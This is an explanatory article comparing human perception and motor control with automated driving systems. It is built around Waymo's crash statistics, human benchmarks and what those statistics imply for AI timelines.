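# Why Self-Driving Cars and Robots Lag Human Perception and Motor Control, and What That Says About AI Timelines

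## How people and machines see, decide and steer

Sensorimotor skill is the ability to turn sensory information into well-timed movement. Walking, catching a ball and driving a car all depend on it, and most adults do these things with little conscious thought. Machines have been slow to acquire this skill. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, yet robots in late 2026 still struggle with ordinary household objects. Researchers call this mismatch Moravec's paradox.

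Cars are the most closely measured example. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions, with no human ready to take over. Driver assistance software steers and brakes, but a human must watch the road and be ready to take over. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, had driven more than 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel by August 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

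People who argue about AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will match human abilities, often bring up how long self-driving cars have taken. Some treat the delay as a warning against optimism, others as a special case. Both arguments depend on what lags and why. Human and machine drivers differ at almost every step from taking in light to turning the wheel.

### The human driver

Only the fovea, a small pit at the centre of the retina, gives sharp vision. It covers about two degrees of the visual field, roughly a thumb's width at arm's length. Detail fades quickly outside it, although peripheral vision still detects movement well enough to trigger a glance. A driver therefore builds up the scene by moving the eyes about three times a second and pausing briefly after each jump, so driving well depends partly on choosing where to look.

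Land and Lee (1994), in *Where we look when we steer*, recorded drivers' gaze direction and steering-wheel angle together on a winding road. The drivers relied on the tangent point, the spot on the inside of a bend where the line of sight just grazes the road's edge. They looked for it one to two seconds before each bend and kept looking back at it through the bend. The wheel followed their gaze about 0.8 seconds later.

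A driver who keeps a steady distance from the inside edge of a curve can steer by the angle to the tangent point alone, because that angle depends on how sharply the road bends. If a car follows a curve of radius R at a distance d from the inside edge, and the tangent point lies at an angle θ from the car's heading, then 1/R = (1 − cos θ)/d, or roughly θ²/2d for small angles in radians. For example, if the edge is 1.5 metres away and the tangent point is 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) off the heading, the curve has a radius of about 75 metres.

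Whether drivers really do this is less certain. *Pursuit Eye-Movements in Curve Driving* reports that in Land and Lee's data, gaze lay within three degrees of the tangent point more than 75% of the time in the first second after turning in. Follow-up studies that counted gaze within two degrees found figures ranging from 10–15% to 50–60%. The question is hard to settle partly because the tangent point and the driver's intended path lie close together in the visual field. *Driver Gaze Behavior Is Different in Normal Curve Driving* compared ordinary driving with driving under an instruction to look at the tangent point. Drivers could steer that way, but in ordinary driving their eyes followed a spot on the road ahead as it moved toward the car. *Coordination of gaze and action during high-speed steering and obstacle avoidance* also says that recent evidence favours waypoints, which are places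 on the road that the driver wants to pass through.

Neither finding rules out that drivers make some use of the tangent point. For a comparison with machines, how many seconds ahead drivers look matters more than which point they look at. Lehtonen, Lappi and colleagues (2014) report that drivers in curves typically look about two seconds ahead and occasionally glance further up the road to plan.

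Drivers need the preview because nerves are slow. When vision guides a movement, the feedback delay, which is the time between an event and the first corrective movement, is roughly a tenth to a quarter of a second. At 65 mph a car covers seven metres in a quarter of a second. *Mechanisms of human cerebellar dysmetria* gives a wider range for the delay, 50 to 400 milliseconds, across different senses and situations. Some of the delay passes before the brain has done much with the signal. According to *The Cerebro-Cerebellum as a Locus of Forward Model*, a visual signal takes about 30 milliseconds to reach the primary visual cortex and about 80 to reach the parietal cortex, which helps to guide action.

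Delay can cause errors as well as postpone their correction. *Dysmetria and Errors in Predictions* illustrates this with a hand reaching for a target under purely delayed feedback. The controller pushes the hand forward. When the hand arrives, the signal still shows it short of the target, so the controller keeps pushing and the hand overshoots. The controller then pulls back too late, and the hand swings past the target in the other direction.

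A one-line model shows how tight the limit is. The hand closes the distance x to its target at a rate proportional to what that distance was τ seconds ago: dx/dt = −k·x(t − τ). It settles without overshooting only if kτ is no more than 1/e, about 0.37. If kτ exceeds π/2, the hand swings back and forth more and more widely. Stronger corrections (a larger k) are meant to make the movement quicker, but with a delay of 0.2 seconds, they make the hand overshoot once k passes about 1.8 per second and make its swings grow once k passes about 7.9.

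The brain gets around the delay in sensory feedback by predicting the body's state. When it sends a command to the muscles, it keeps a copy, and a *forward model* combines that copy with the latest estimate of the body's state to compute the next state. The brain can then base corrections on where the hand should be by now, without waiting for the senses. When feedback arrives, the brain compares it with the prediction and uses the difference to update the model. *Habituation to Feedback Delay Restores Degraded Visuomotor Adaptation* calls this idea widely accepted, citing the neuroscientist Daniel Wolpert and colleagues. *Towards a neuro-computational account of prism adaptation* contrasts the forward model with an inverse model, which works from a goal back to the action that would achieve it.

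Optimal feedback control, a framework that the neuroscientist Emanuel Todorov helped develop, adds a rule about which errors to correct. *Out of control*, a review of control theory and anxiety disorders, explains that the body receives late and noisy feedback and can reach the same goal through many different movements. According to Todorov, the nervous system uses that freedom and corrects mainly the deviations that threaten the goal. For example, a driver who drifts ten centimetres inside a wide lane can leave the drift uncorrected.

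Forward models cannot anticipate some events. *Sensorimotor control* models how the brain might compute present and future states from delayed signals, but notes that fast, random disturbances remain unpredictable and can destabilise control. A child running out from behind a van is close to such a disturbance. A driver's best protection is to use knowledge of streets and children before the child appears.

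### The driving software

The classical design for an automated car has five successive stages: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control (Kapse, 2026, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*). Cameras supply colour and texture. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar measures the range and speed of objects even in bad weather. Satellite positioning and motion sensors track the car itself. The sixth generation of Waymo's hardware has 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars and external microphones, with a range of up to 500 metres, according to Waymo (2024). These sensors cover all directions at once, so the car can't be looking the wrong way, as a human driver can.

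Perception software uses the sensor readings to identify lanes, signals and objects, and gives each a position and a label. Prediction software estimates a few possible paths for every moving object, usually with a probability for each. The planner compares candidate paths for the car, penalises those that risk a collision, break a rule or require harsh braking, and selects one. Control software converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. The cycle repeats many times a second.

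Engineers like this arrangement because they can trace a fault to the stage that produced it. But errors in one stage affect the later ones. In Kapse's example, a misread traffic light leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. Information is also lost between stages. A detector may pass on only a box and the label "pedestrian", so the planner can't take into account that the pedestrian is staring at a phone. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, add that developers may tune perception for detection scores that are only weakly related to good planning.

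The alternative is to train a network on the whole task. ALVINN, an early version from 1989, took a camera image of 30 by 32 units and a laser image of 8 by 32, passed them through 29 hidden units and output a steering direction. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines the modern form, end-to-end driving, as a single neural network that maps sensor observations to actions or planned paths.

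Most such networks learn by imitation. Training adjusts them until their output matches what human drivers did in recorded situations. Guan and colleagues describe two weaknesses of plain imitation. First, the same view of a junction can call for a left turn, a right turn or neither, so later systems also take a route command as input. Second, and harder to fix, a small mistake puts the car in a position that good human drivers rarely got into, where the training data are thin and the next output is likely to be worse. Developers have added artificial deviations to the data so that the network also learns to recover. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards or penalties, exposes the network to its own mistakes, but Kapse notes that it needs far more experience.

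Newer models add a language component because, according to *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026), it gives developers a way to inspect the model's reasoning and brings in general knowledge of the world. That knowledge might help with the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter.

In practice the two designs have moved toward each other. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system with two parts side by side. A fast "sensor fusion encoder" combines camera, lidar and radar readings into objects and learned numerical summaries. A slower vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, handles scenes that call for general knowledge. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning beside a lane that is physically clear, and the model can prompt the car to take another route. Both parts feed a "world decoder"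 that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. A separate layer checks those paths before the car follows them.

Waymo's network is end to end in one sense, because training signals run backward through all its parts. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov explains that "end to end" describes a way of training, and that a network trained this way can still have modules. Tesla and the British company Wayve put more weight on having one large network. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo has an interest in that conclusion, since strict standards favour the firm with the longest record. Understanding AI suspects that both camps exaggerate the difference, and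 notes that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system".

### A pedestrian steps out from behind a van

Suppose a child is about to run into the street in front of a parked van. A practised driver may already have slowed because school starts in ten minutes and children are about. If not, the driver first notices movement at the blurred edge of vision, looks towards it, recognises a child and moves a foot to the brake. When the child is a real surprise, this sequence commonly takes a second or more, several times the feedback delay of a movement already under way. Once braking begins, prediction helps the driver press hard and steer at the same time without swerving wildly.

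An automated car's sensors detect the child as soon as any part of the body clears the van. Lidar may detect the child's feet even earlier, from pulses that pass under the van. The software needs a few successive readings to estimate the child's speed and direction. It then predicts a path across the lane, rejects every plan that meets that path, and brakes. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov used a similar example, an object appearing from behind a parked car, to explain to Understanding AI why the company keeps a fast encoder alongside its slower language model.

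Something close to it happened in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, describes a nine-year-old who got out of a car in a queue near her school at about 8:30 a.m. and ran into the road between two stopped vehicles. An empty Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, braked but hit her. She reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gives a contact speed below 6 mph and says a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. That estimate comes from Waymo's own model, though it is peer-reviewed, and assumes both drivers were already travelling at 17 mph.

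NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened the US road safety regulator's investigation into whether the car showed appropriate caution so near a school at drop-off time. Caution matters as much as reflexes because stopping distance also depends on speed. The distance is vt + v²/2a, where v is speed, t is the time before the brakes engage and a is the deceleration. With hard braking at 8 metres per second squared from 17 mph, a machine that needs 0.2 seconds to react stops in about 5.1 metres, and a person who needs a full second takes 11.2. The same person travelling at 10 mph stops in 5.7 metres, so slowing down early because children are near makes up for almost all of the machine's advantage in reaction time.

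### Automation levels and operating domains

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels by what the feature does and what remains for the human.

| Level | SAE name | The feature | The human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Warns or intervenes for a moment at most | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Controls steering or speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
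| 2 | Partial driving automation | Controls steering and speed | Watches the road, ready to intervene at once |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Does all the driving in set conditions | Sits in the driver's seat and takes over on request |
| 4 | High driving automation | Does all the driving in set conditions and stops safely if something fails | Has no driving role |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Does all the driving in all conditions | Has no driving role |

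In everyday use, "driver assistance" covers Levels 1 and 2. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) uses "automated driving system" for Level 3 and above, although only Levels 4 and 5 don't need a human ready to take over. Waymo's cars are Level 4, and Level 5 vehicles do not yet exist, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers. People still sometimes help Level 4 cars. After the Santa Monica collision, a Waymo employee in Michigan called 911 and gave the car directions for moving to the kerb. Helping a stuck vehicle from afar by answering its query or suggesting a path is known in the industry as remote assistance.

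The "set conditions" in the table are the roads, speeds, weather and areas in which an automated system may drive. Together they make up its operating domain, which engineers call the "operational design domain" and which can be very small. Until recently, Level 3 systems from German carmakers worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026). They cost €6,000 to €7,000 and regularly switched themselves off. BMW is now dropping its version from the 7 Series, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its own.

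A higher automation level does not prove greater skill. A Level 2 feature may handle far more roads than a Level 3 one, but the driver has to catch its mistakes. Liability also depends on the level, since the manufacturer is responsible for a crash that happens while a system at Level 3 or above is driving.

### Four meanings of "lagging humans"

Whether machines lag human drivers depends on what one measures. The usual measure is average safety in crashes per mile, ideally counting crashes of the same severity on the same roads. Matching the roads is easy to get wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any driver has one crash per million easy miles and ten per million hard miles. People who drive 80% easy miles and 20% hard ones will have 2.8 crashes per million miles, while an equally skilled machine that stays on easy roads will have one. A fair comparison has to use the human crash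 rate on the roads the machine drives.

The same example illustrates another meaning, the range of conditions a driver can handle. Licensed adults drive in unfamiliar towns, through heavy rain and past improvised roadworks, sometimes badly but usually without help. An automated car can be safer than human drivers within its operating domain, the places and conditions it is designed for, but unable to drive outside it. Its makers extend that domain piece by piece. Waymo (2026), for instance, presented its sixth-generation system as a way to expand into places with extreme winter weather.

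Machines can also lag people in data efficiency, which is how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience. A machine that drives as well as a person may have needed vastly more driving to learn. This matters more for AI timelines than for passengers, because a method that needs millions of examples will spread slowly to tasks for which nobody has recorded them.

The remaining meaning is fineness of control, the precision and timing of movement. Driving is only a light test of it. A driver uses a steering wheel, an accelerator and a brake on a surface built to be smooth, and in ordinary traffic tries to keep the car from touching anything. A human hand can move its joints in more than twenty independent ways, and does most of its work in contact with things that slip, bend or break. Robots could stay far behind people in dexterity, the skill of handling objects where contact,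 force and touch matter, even if every car drove itself.

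## Waymo's crash record against human drivers

Machines' best claim to out-drive people is their crash rate per mile, although almost all the evidence is about one company, Waymo. The strongest outside test is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), published in July 2026 by IIHS, the insurers' research institute. It compared Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel to human drivers in four urban areas between 2021 and 2024. The Waymo cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes (those serious enough that a reasonable person would report them to the police) per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

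Teoh and colleagues spent most of their effort deciding which crashes to count. Since 2021 a federal order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and until June 2025 they had to report almost any contact. One report was of a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. The researchers started with 1,692 records from all companies and merged repeated reports of the same event, which left 977 incidents. They then removed those that happened off public roads, those in which a human was driving and those that were not really crashes, leaving 736.

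The three researchers read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's costly sensors and the company name on its sides. At least two had to agree on an answer, and all three discussed the cases where no two did. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents. Of these, 89 involved Waymo cars, 64 of them with no human driver.

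Such judgements are subjective, but it would take many mistakes to overturn the result. At the human rate, Waymo's 50 million driverless miles would have produced about 203 crashes. For Waymo to have had that many, the researchers must have wrongly dismissed about 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo incidents they judged too minor. They also counted every "maybe" as a "yes", and without the "maybes" Waymo's rate falls to about 0.5 crashes per million miles.

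The results vary by city:

| Urban area | Waymo driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Austin is the only place where Waymo did worse than human drivers, by 3%, but its rate there is based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles. By the usual formula for rare events, that is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so the Austin figure is almost no evidence either way. Phoenix accounts for more than half the miles and nearly half the crashes, so it dominates the total.

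### Newer mileage and insurance claims

Waymo's own figures cover more than five times as many miles. The latest set, announced on September 24 (Waymo, 2026) and detailed on Waymo's data hub, covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Compared with an average human driver covering the same distance in the same places, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. They also had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists.

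The extra miles settle some points that were uncertain in the smaller IIHS sample. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo crashed with cyclists at a slightly higher rate than human drivers, but they had only three such crashes. In the larger data set, Waymo had nine crashes that injured a cyclist, compared with 65 expected at the human benchmark rate. Waymo has now also driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

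Waymo chose the methods behind these numbers, but it publishes the mileage and the list of crashes, so others can redo the calculations. The results depend heavily on the human benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo compares its cars with human drivers who have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues puts the human rate there at 1.27. Part of the difference comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Much of the rest probably arises because the IIHS figure averages over a whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, whereas Waymo weights its benchmark toward the dense districts where its cars drive most and where people crash more often. Both studies find that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but they differ on how many human drivers would have had, and so on whether the reduction is 76% or 90%.

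Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports or anyone's reading of crash descriptions. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Waymo (2024) reported nearly the same reductions, 86% and 90%, against human-driven cars of model years 2018 to 2021, many of which had automatic emergency braking and similar aids.

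Those percentages are based on only nine property claims and two injury claims, according to Jang's *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). If about 25 injury claims would be expected at the human rate, two observed claims are compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from about 70% to 99%, which is large even at the low end.

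### What makes the comparison hard

According to federal estimates, American drivers fail to report more than half of all crashes and about a third of those that injure someone. Waymo reports nearly all of its crashes, because its sensors register small impacts and the regulator can punish omissions. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) counts 797 Waymo crashes in six months of federal records. In 41% of the vehicle collisions that Waymo has reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph, so comparing Waymo's total with police statistics would make its cars look more dangerous than they are.

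Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of human injury crashes. Adjusting for this raises its human benchmark to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, against 0.67 for its own cars, a reduction of 82%. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%. Nobody knows the right adjustment for each city, but Waymo's rate is lower with or without it. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag crashes, where the reduction is also 82%.

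Waymo's cars and human drivers were compared on different mixes of roads. Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways from both sets of data because Waymo was not yet running driverless trips on them, but they could not match the remaining roads by speed. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. None of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was above 45 mph, compared with about a fifth of human crashes. Crashes on slow streets are less severe, which makes Waymo's injury record look better. But busy city streets also produce more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs, which makes its total crash rate look worse. Waymo's weighting by district partly corrects for this but does not adjust for the hour of the day. None of Waymo's five cities gets much snow.

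**Many of the cars are empty.** A robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car, and 25 of those caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with people on board. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured this effect across all companies' driverless cars. Someone was hurt in 28% of their more serious crashes and in 66% of comparable human ones. The share was 44% when the driverless car was occupied, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

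That finding weakens claims about how mild Waymo's crashes are. It doesn't affect the overall crash rate, since an empty car can hit things as easily as a full one. Airbags in Waymo's cars also deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and the rate of crashes that set them off was 95% lower than for human-driven cars. Exposing fewer people to crashes may benefit the public, as Teoh and colleagues point out, but robotaxis could cancel that benefit if they add traffic.

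**The average human crash rate includes crashes by drivers who are drunk, tired, texting or speeding, and by drivers in old cars.** Beating that average shows that replacing ordinary driving with Waymo's would reduce crashes, but not that Waymo drives better than a sober person who is paying attention.

The data don't support a related claim by critics quoted by Infobae, that comparing new, sensor-laden cars with a fleet full of old ones mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Waymo estimates that emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which make up about a quarter of all crashes, so it would prevent roughly one crash in eight. Waymo's largest reductions come at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes compared with the benchmark's 404, and current braking aids do little there. The Swiss Re comparison with newer cars is also evidence against the critics'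 claim.

Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that summary dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down odd failures, traffic jams and minor incidents, Infobae reports. Crash rates do omit those things. A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes without hitting anyone isn't counted, and neither were most of the entries into closed freeway lanes that led to California's ban.

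### The attentive-driver benchmark

Waymo has built a stricter human standard for its internal tests, a model of a driver who is sober, awake and already looking at the hazard when it develops. It calls this driver "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", or NIEON. Engineers put the modelled driver in the car's place in a recorded or reconstructed conflict and calculate when that driver would brake or swerve and how hard any impact would be. Waymo used a model of this kind to estimate that an attentive human would have hit the child in Santa Monica at about 14 mph.

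The model cannot produce a crash rate, because that requires mileage, and nobody records how many miles people drive while fully alert and looking in the right direction. Police may note after a crash that a driver was drunk, but nobody records the miles that drunk drivers cover without crashing. Waymo gives this lack of mileage data as its reason for using all drivers as the public benchmark.

To match Waymo in the IIHS study, a sober, attentive driver would need to have 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than average. That would mean avoiding many crashes that other people cause, and even a careful driver can do little about being hit from behind while stopped at a red light. Waymo therefore plausibly beats most attentive drivers too, but the crash data do not establish it.

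Waymo also simulated real fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, replacing each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The second figure is more informative, because a car that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights will rarely start such a crash. But the 82% comes from Waymo's own simulation, which starts from the moment of conflict, and a cautious person might have slowed down well before then.

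### Where the remaining crashes happen

Teoh and colleagues found that in two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven cars were, but with only 13 such crashes, that reduction could be due to chance. Crashes that involved no other vehicle were 85% less frequent for Waymo than for human drivers.

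Jang's November 2026 paper, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, covers companies that publish no mileage, so their crash rates can't be calculated. Jang instead examined what kinds of crashes driverless cars have, using a language model to sort federal crash descriptions into the categories the government uses for a national sample of police-reported crashes. The comparison used 576 driverless incidents from 2021 to 2024, most of them Waymo's. Jang filtered these incidents using several definitions of a serious crash and accepted a difference only if it held under all of them.

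Two types of crash made up a smaller share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, Waymo's share was between 23% and 46% of the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, it was between 19% and 56%. Because Waymo also has fewer crashes per mile overall, its rates for these two types are even further below the human rates than its overall crash rate is. Jang's results therefore fit Waymo's own breakdown, in which its rate of single-vehicle injury crashes was 97% lower than that of human drivers and its rate of intersection injury crashes was 96% lower.

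The finding about turns is the less certain of the two. The language model picked the right crash category about 74% of the time where Jang could check it, but the federal data contain nothing to check its labels for turns across a path. In the single-vehicle category, which Jang could check, the model's errors made the difference look smaller than it was.

Jang also compared how often cars strike and are struck in rear-end crashes. In human traffic the ratio of striking to struck cars is 1, because every rear-end crash between two cars has one of each. For driverless cars it was 0.12. They were stationary in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. This is evidence against the possibility that the ratio is low because driverless cars brake abruptly and get hit from behind, since we would then expect them to be stationary unusually often. In other kinds of crash,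 they were stationary far more often than human-driven cars. In sideswipes between cars going the same way, for example, the driverless car had stopped in 65% of cases and the human-driven one in 6%.

### Darkness, dawn and dusk

In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes. Waymo's cars may have trouble perceiving in poor light, or they may just drive more at night than ordinary drivers do. Telling these explanations apart would require mileage by lighting condition, which neither Waymo nor the government publishes.

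Waymo's cars had 26 crashes in the dark over 50 million miles of driving, day and night combined. That is 0.52 per million miles, compared with 1.09 for human drivers on the same basis. If Waymo's cars did the same share of their driving in the dark as people do, their night-time crash rate was about half the human one. If they did a larger share, it was lower still. Their rate could be worse than the human one only if they did less than half as much of their driving in the dark, which is unlikely for a taxi service that runs around the clock. The same calculation for daylight gives about a quarter of the human rate. Waymo's advantage may be smaller at night, or its cars may just do more of their driving then than people do.

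Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding, in a 2024 article in *Nature Communications*, matched 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance against 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. Jang reports that they found the automated vehicles less likely than human-driven ones to crash in most situations, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely when turning.

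Those multiples do not transfer directly to Waymo's current cars because the sample mixes driverless cars with human-supervised cars, including ordinary cars with driver assistance. The turning result seems to conflict with Jang's, but Jang studied only driverless cars and separated turns across traffic from other turns. The IIHS study cannot be used to test the claim about twilight because it groups dawn and dusk with daylight. It is still unknown whether low sun or fading light impairs Waymo's cars, and mileage broken down by hour would help considerably in finding out.

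### Other automated drivers

Waymo's record doesn't show that other companies' driverless cars are as safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), which covers San Francisco's early driverless period, reported 14.1 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 15.5 for human Uber drivers. Cars from Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless service in October 2023, had 58.6 in one phase of operation and 63.9 in another. These rates include far more minor contacts than the IIHS figures do, and Waymo's comes from only about a million miles. Even so, Cruise's rate was more than four times Waymo's, although both companies had permission to run driverless cars in the same city.

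The gap is far wider for open-source software. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware, an open-source automated driving system that many researchers use. In simulated city traffic, it crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of human drivers in Michigan, who crash about three times per million miles.

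The test ran Autoware on a full course of junctions and roundabouts copied from a track at the University of Michigan. Because crashes are rare in normal traffic, the researchers made other vehicles behave dangerously more often than real ones do. They weighted each event by how often it would occur in reality, so the final rate still described ordinary traffic. With no automated car present, the simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the real figure of 3.00.

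Liu and colleagues also gave Autoware a kind of driving test covering 14 skills, and it passed six. It followed other cars safely, obeyed traffic lights and gave way at crosswalks. But it hit the pedestrian in 79% of trials where someone crossed outside a crosswalk, and it collided in 71% of trials where an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane.

The crashes came from prediction and planning, not vision, because the researchers bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave it the true positions of everything around it. At roundabouts, for instance, Autoware kept going when it had right of way, even when another car was clearly about to cut in. At one junction, it stopped in the middle to let through a car that was facing a red light, because its prediction software didn't account for traffic signals, which human drivers consider without noticing.

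The 1,000-fold figure comes from an earlier version of the work, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), so it describes software from 2025 or before. It shows how much of Waymo's result depends on years of engineering that a competent public project has not reproduced, but it cannot be used to judge the best commercial systems.

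### What the mileage can establish about deaths

Fatal crashes are so rare that even hundreds of millions of miles leave their true rate uncertain. If they occur at random at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. So if a fleet drives n miles without a fatal crash, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, any true rate above about 3/n.

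Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this rule in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it did no worse. That would take 100 test cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before releasing them.

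Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026 and has passed 275 million since. But the rule no longer applies to its record, because at least one person has died in a crash that involved one of its cars. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a fatal crash from September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where another car hit the rider and drove off. The rider died, though few people would blame the Waymo car.

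The workable way to compare Waymo with human drivers is to count every fatal crash each is involved in, whoever was at fault. Counting only the deaths that Waymo's software caused would require a matching figure for human drivers, and no public source gives miles per fatal crash caused. A fatal collision between two cars is one crash but two involvements, one for each vehicle, so the human rate of involvements is higher than the rate of crashes. Comparing Waymo's rate of involvements with the human death rate from *Driving to Safety* would set Waymo too hard a test.

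The IIHS data give a suitable human rate of about 2.2 involvements per 100 million miles (4,895 in 222 billion miles). At that rate, human drivers would have had about six involvements over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. For each possible Waymo count, the table shows the highest true rate compatible with that count at 95% confidence, and the chance that drivers at the human rate would have had that many involvements or fewer.

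| Fatal crashes involving Waymo cars | Upper bound per 100 million miles | Chance of this few or fewer at the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 2.3 | 6% |
| 3 | 2.9 | 15% |

Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes. The figures on its hub work out to about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 predicted by the benchmark. Three is therefore a rough upper limit on fatal crashes, unless another went uncounted because of a missing police report. At least one crash was fatal, the one that killed the motorcyclist, so the true number is probably between one and three. One would be good evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but three would not settle the question. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. The human rate is also approximate,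 since it averages over whole urban areas and leaves out Atlanta.

The safer Waymo's cars are, the fewer miles it needs to show that they are involved in fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. If the true reduction is 80%, about 290 million miles would give a better than 80% chance of showing some reduction, and the fleet has probably passed that total since June. If the true reduction is 50%, a similar chance would take about 950 million miles. Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would reach 950 million around the end of 2029.

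By then the cars will be running different software. In the paper on insurance pricing, Jang treats each release as a sudden change in risk, whereas the risk from human drivers changes slowly, and argues that experience in a few cities does not automatically carry over to new ones. Waymo replies that safety researchers routinely pool different versions of a technology, and that most of its miles are recent because its fleet has grown so fast. The margin for crashes that injure people is wide enough to absorb considerable variation between versions, but the billion pooled miles needed to assess deaths would come mostly from cars that Waymo had already replaced.

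## Closed freeway lanes, floodwater and police signals

Crash rates do not include cases where a car drives between cones into a lane where people are working and leaves without touching anyone. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway ramps or lanes at least 24 times between April and November 2026. California then banned them from its freeways while their crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. Since the autumn of 2025, the cars have also driven into floodwater, passed stopped school buses and, in at least one case, started moving without a police officer's permission.

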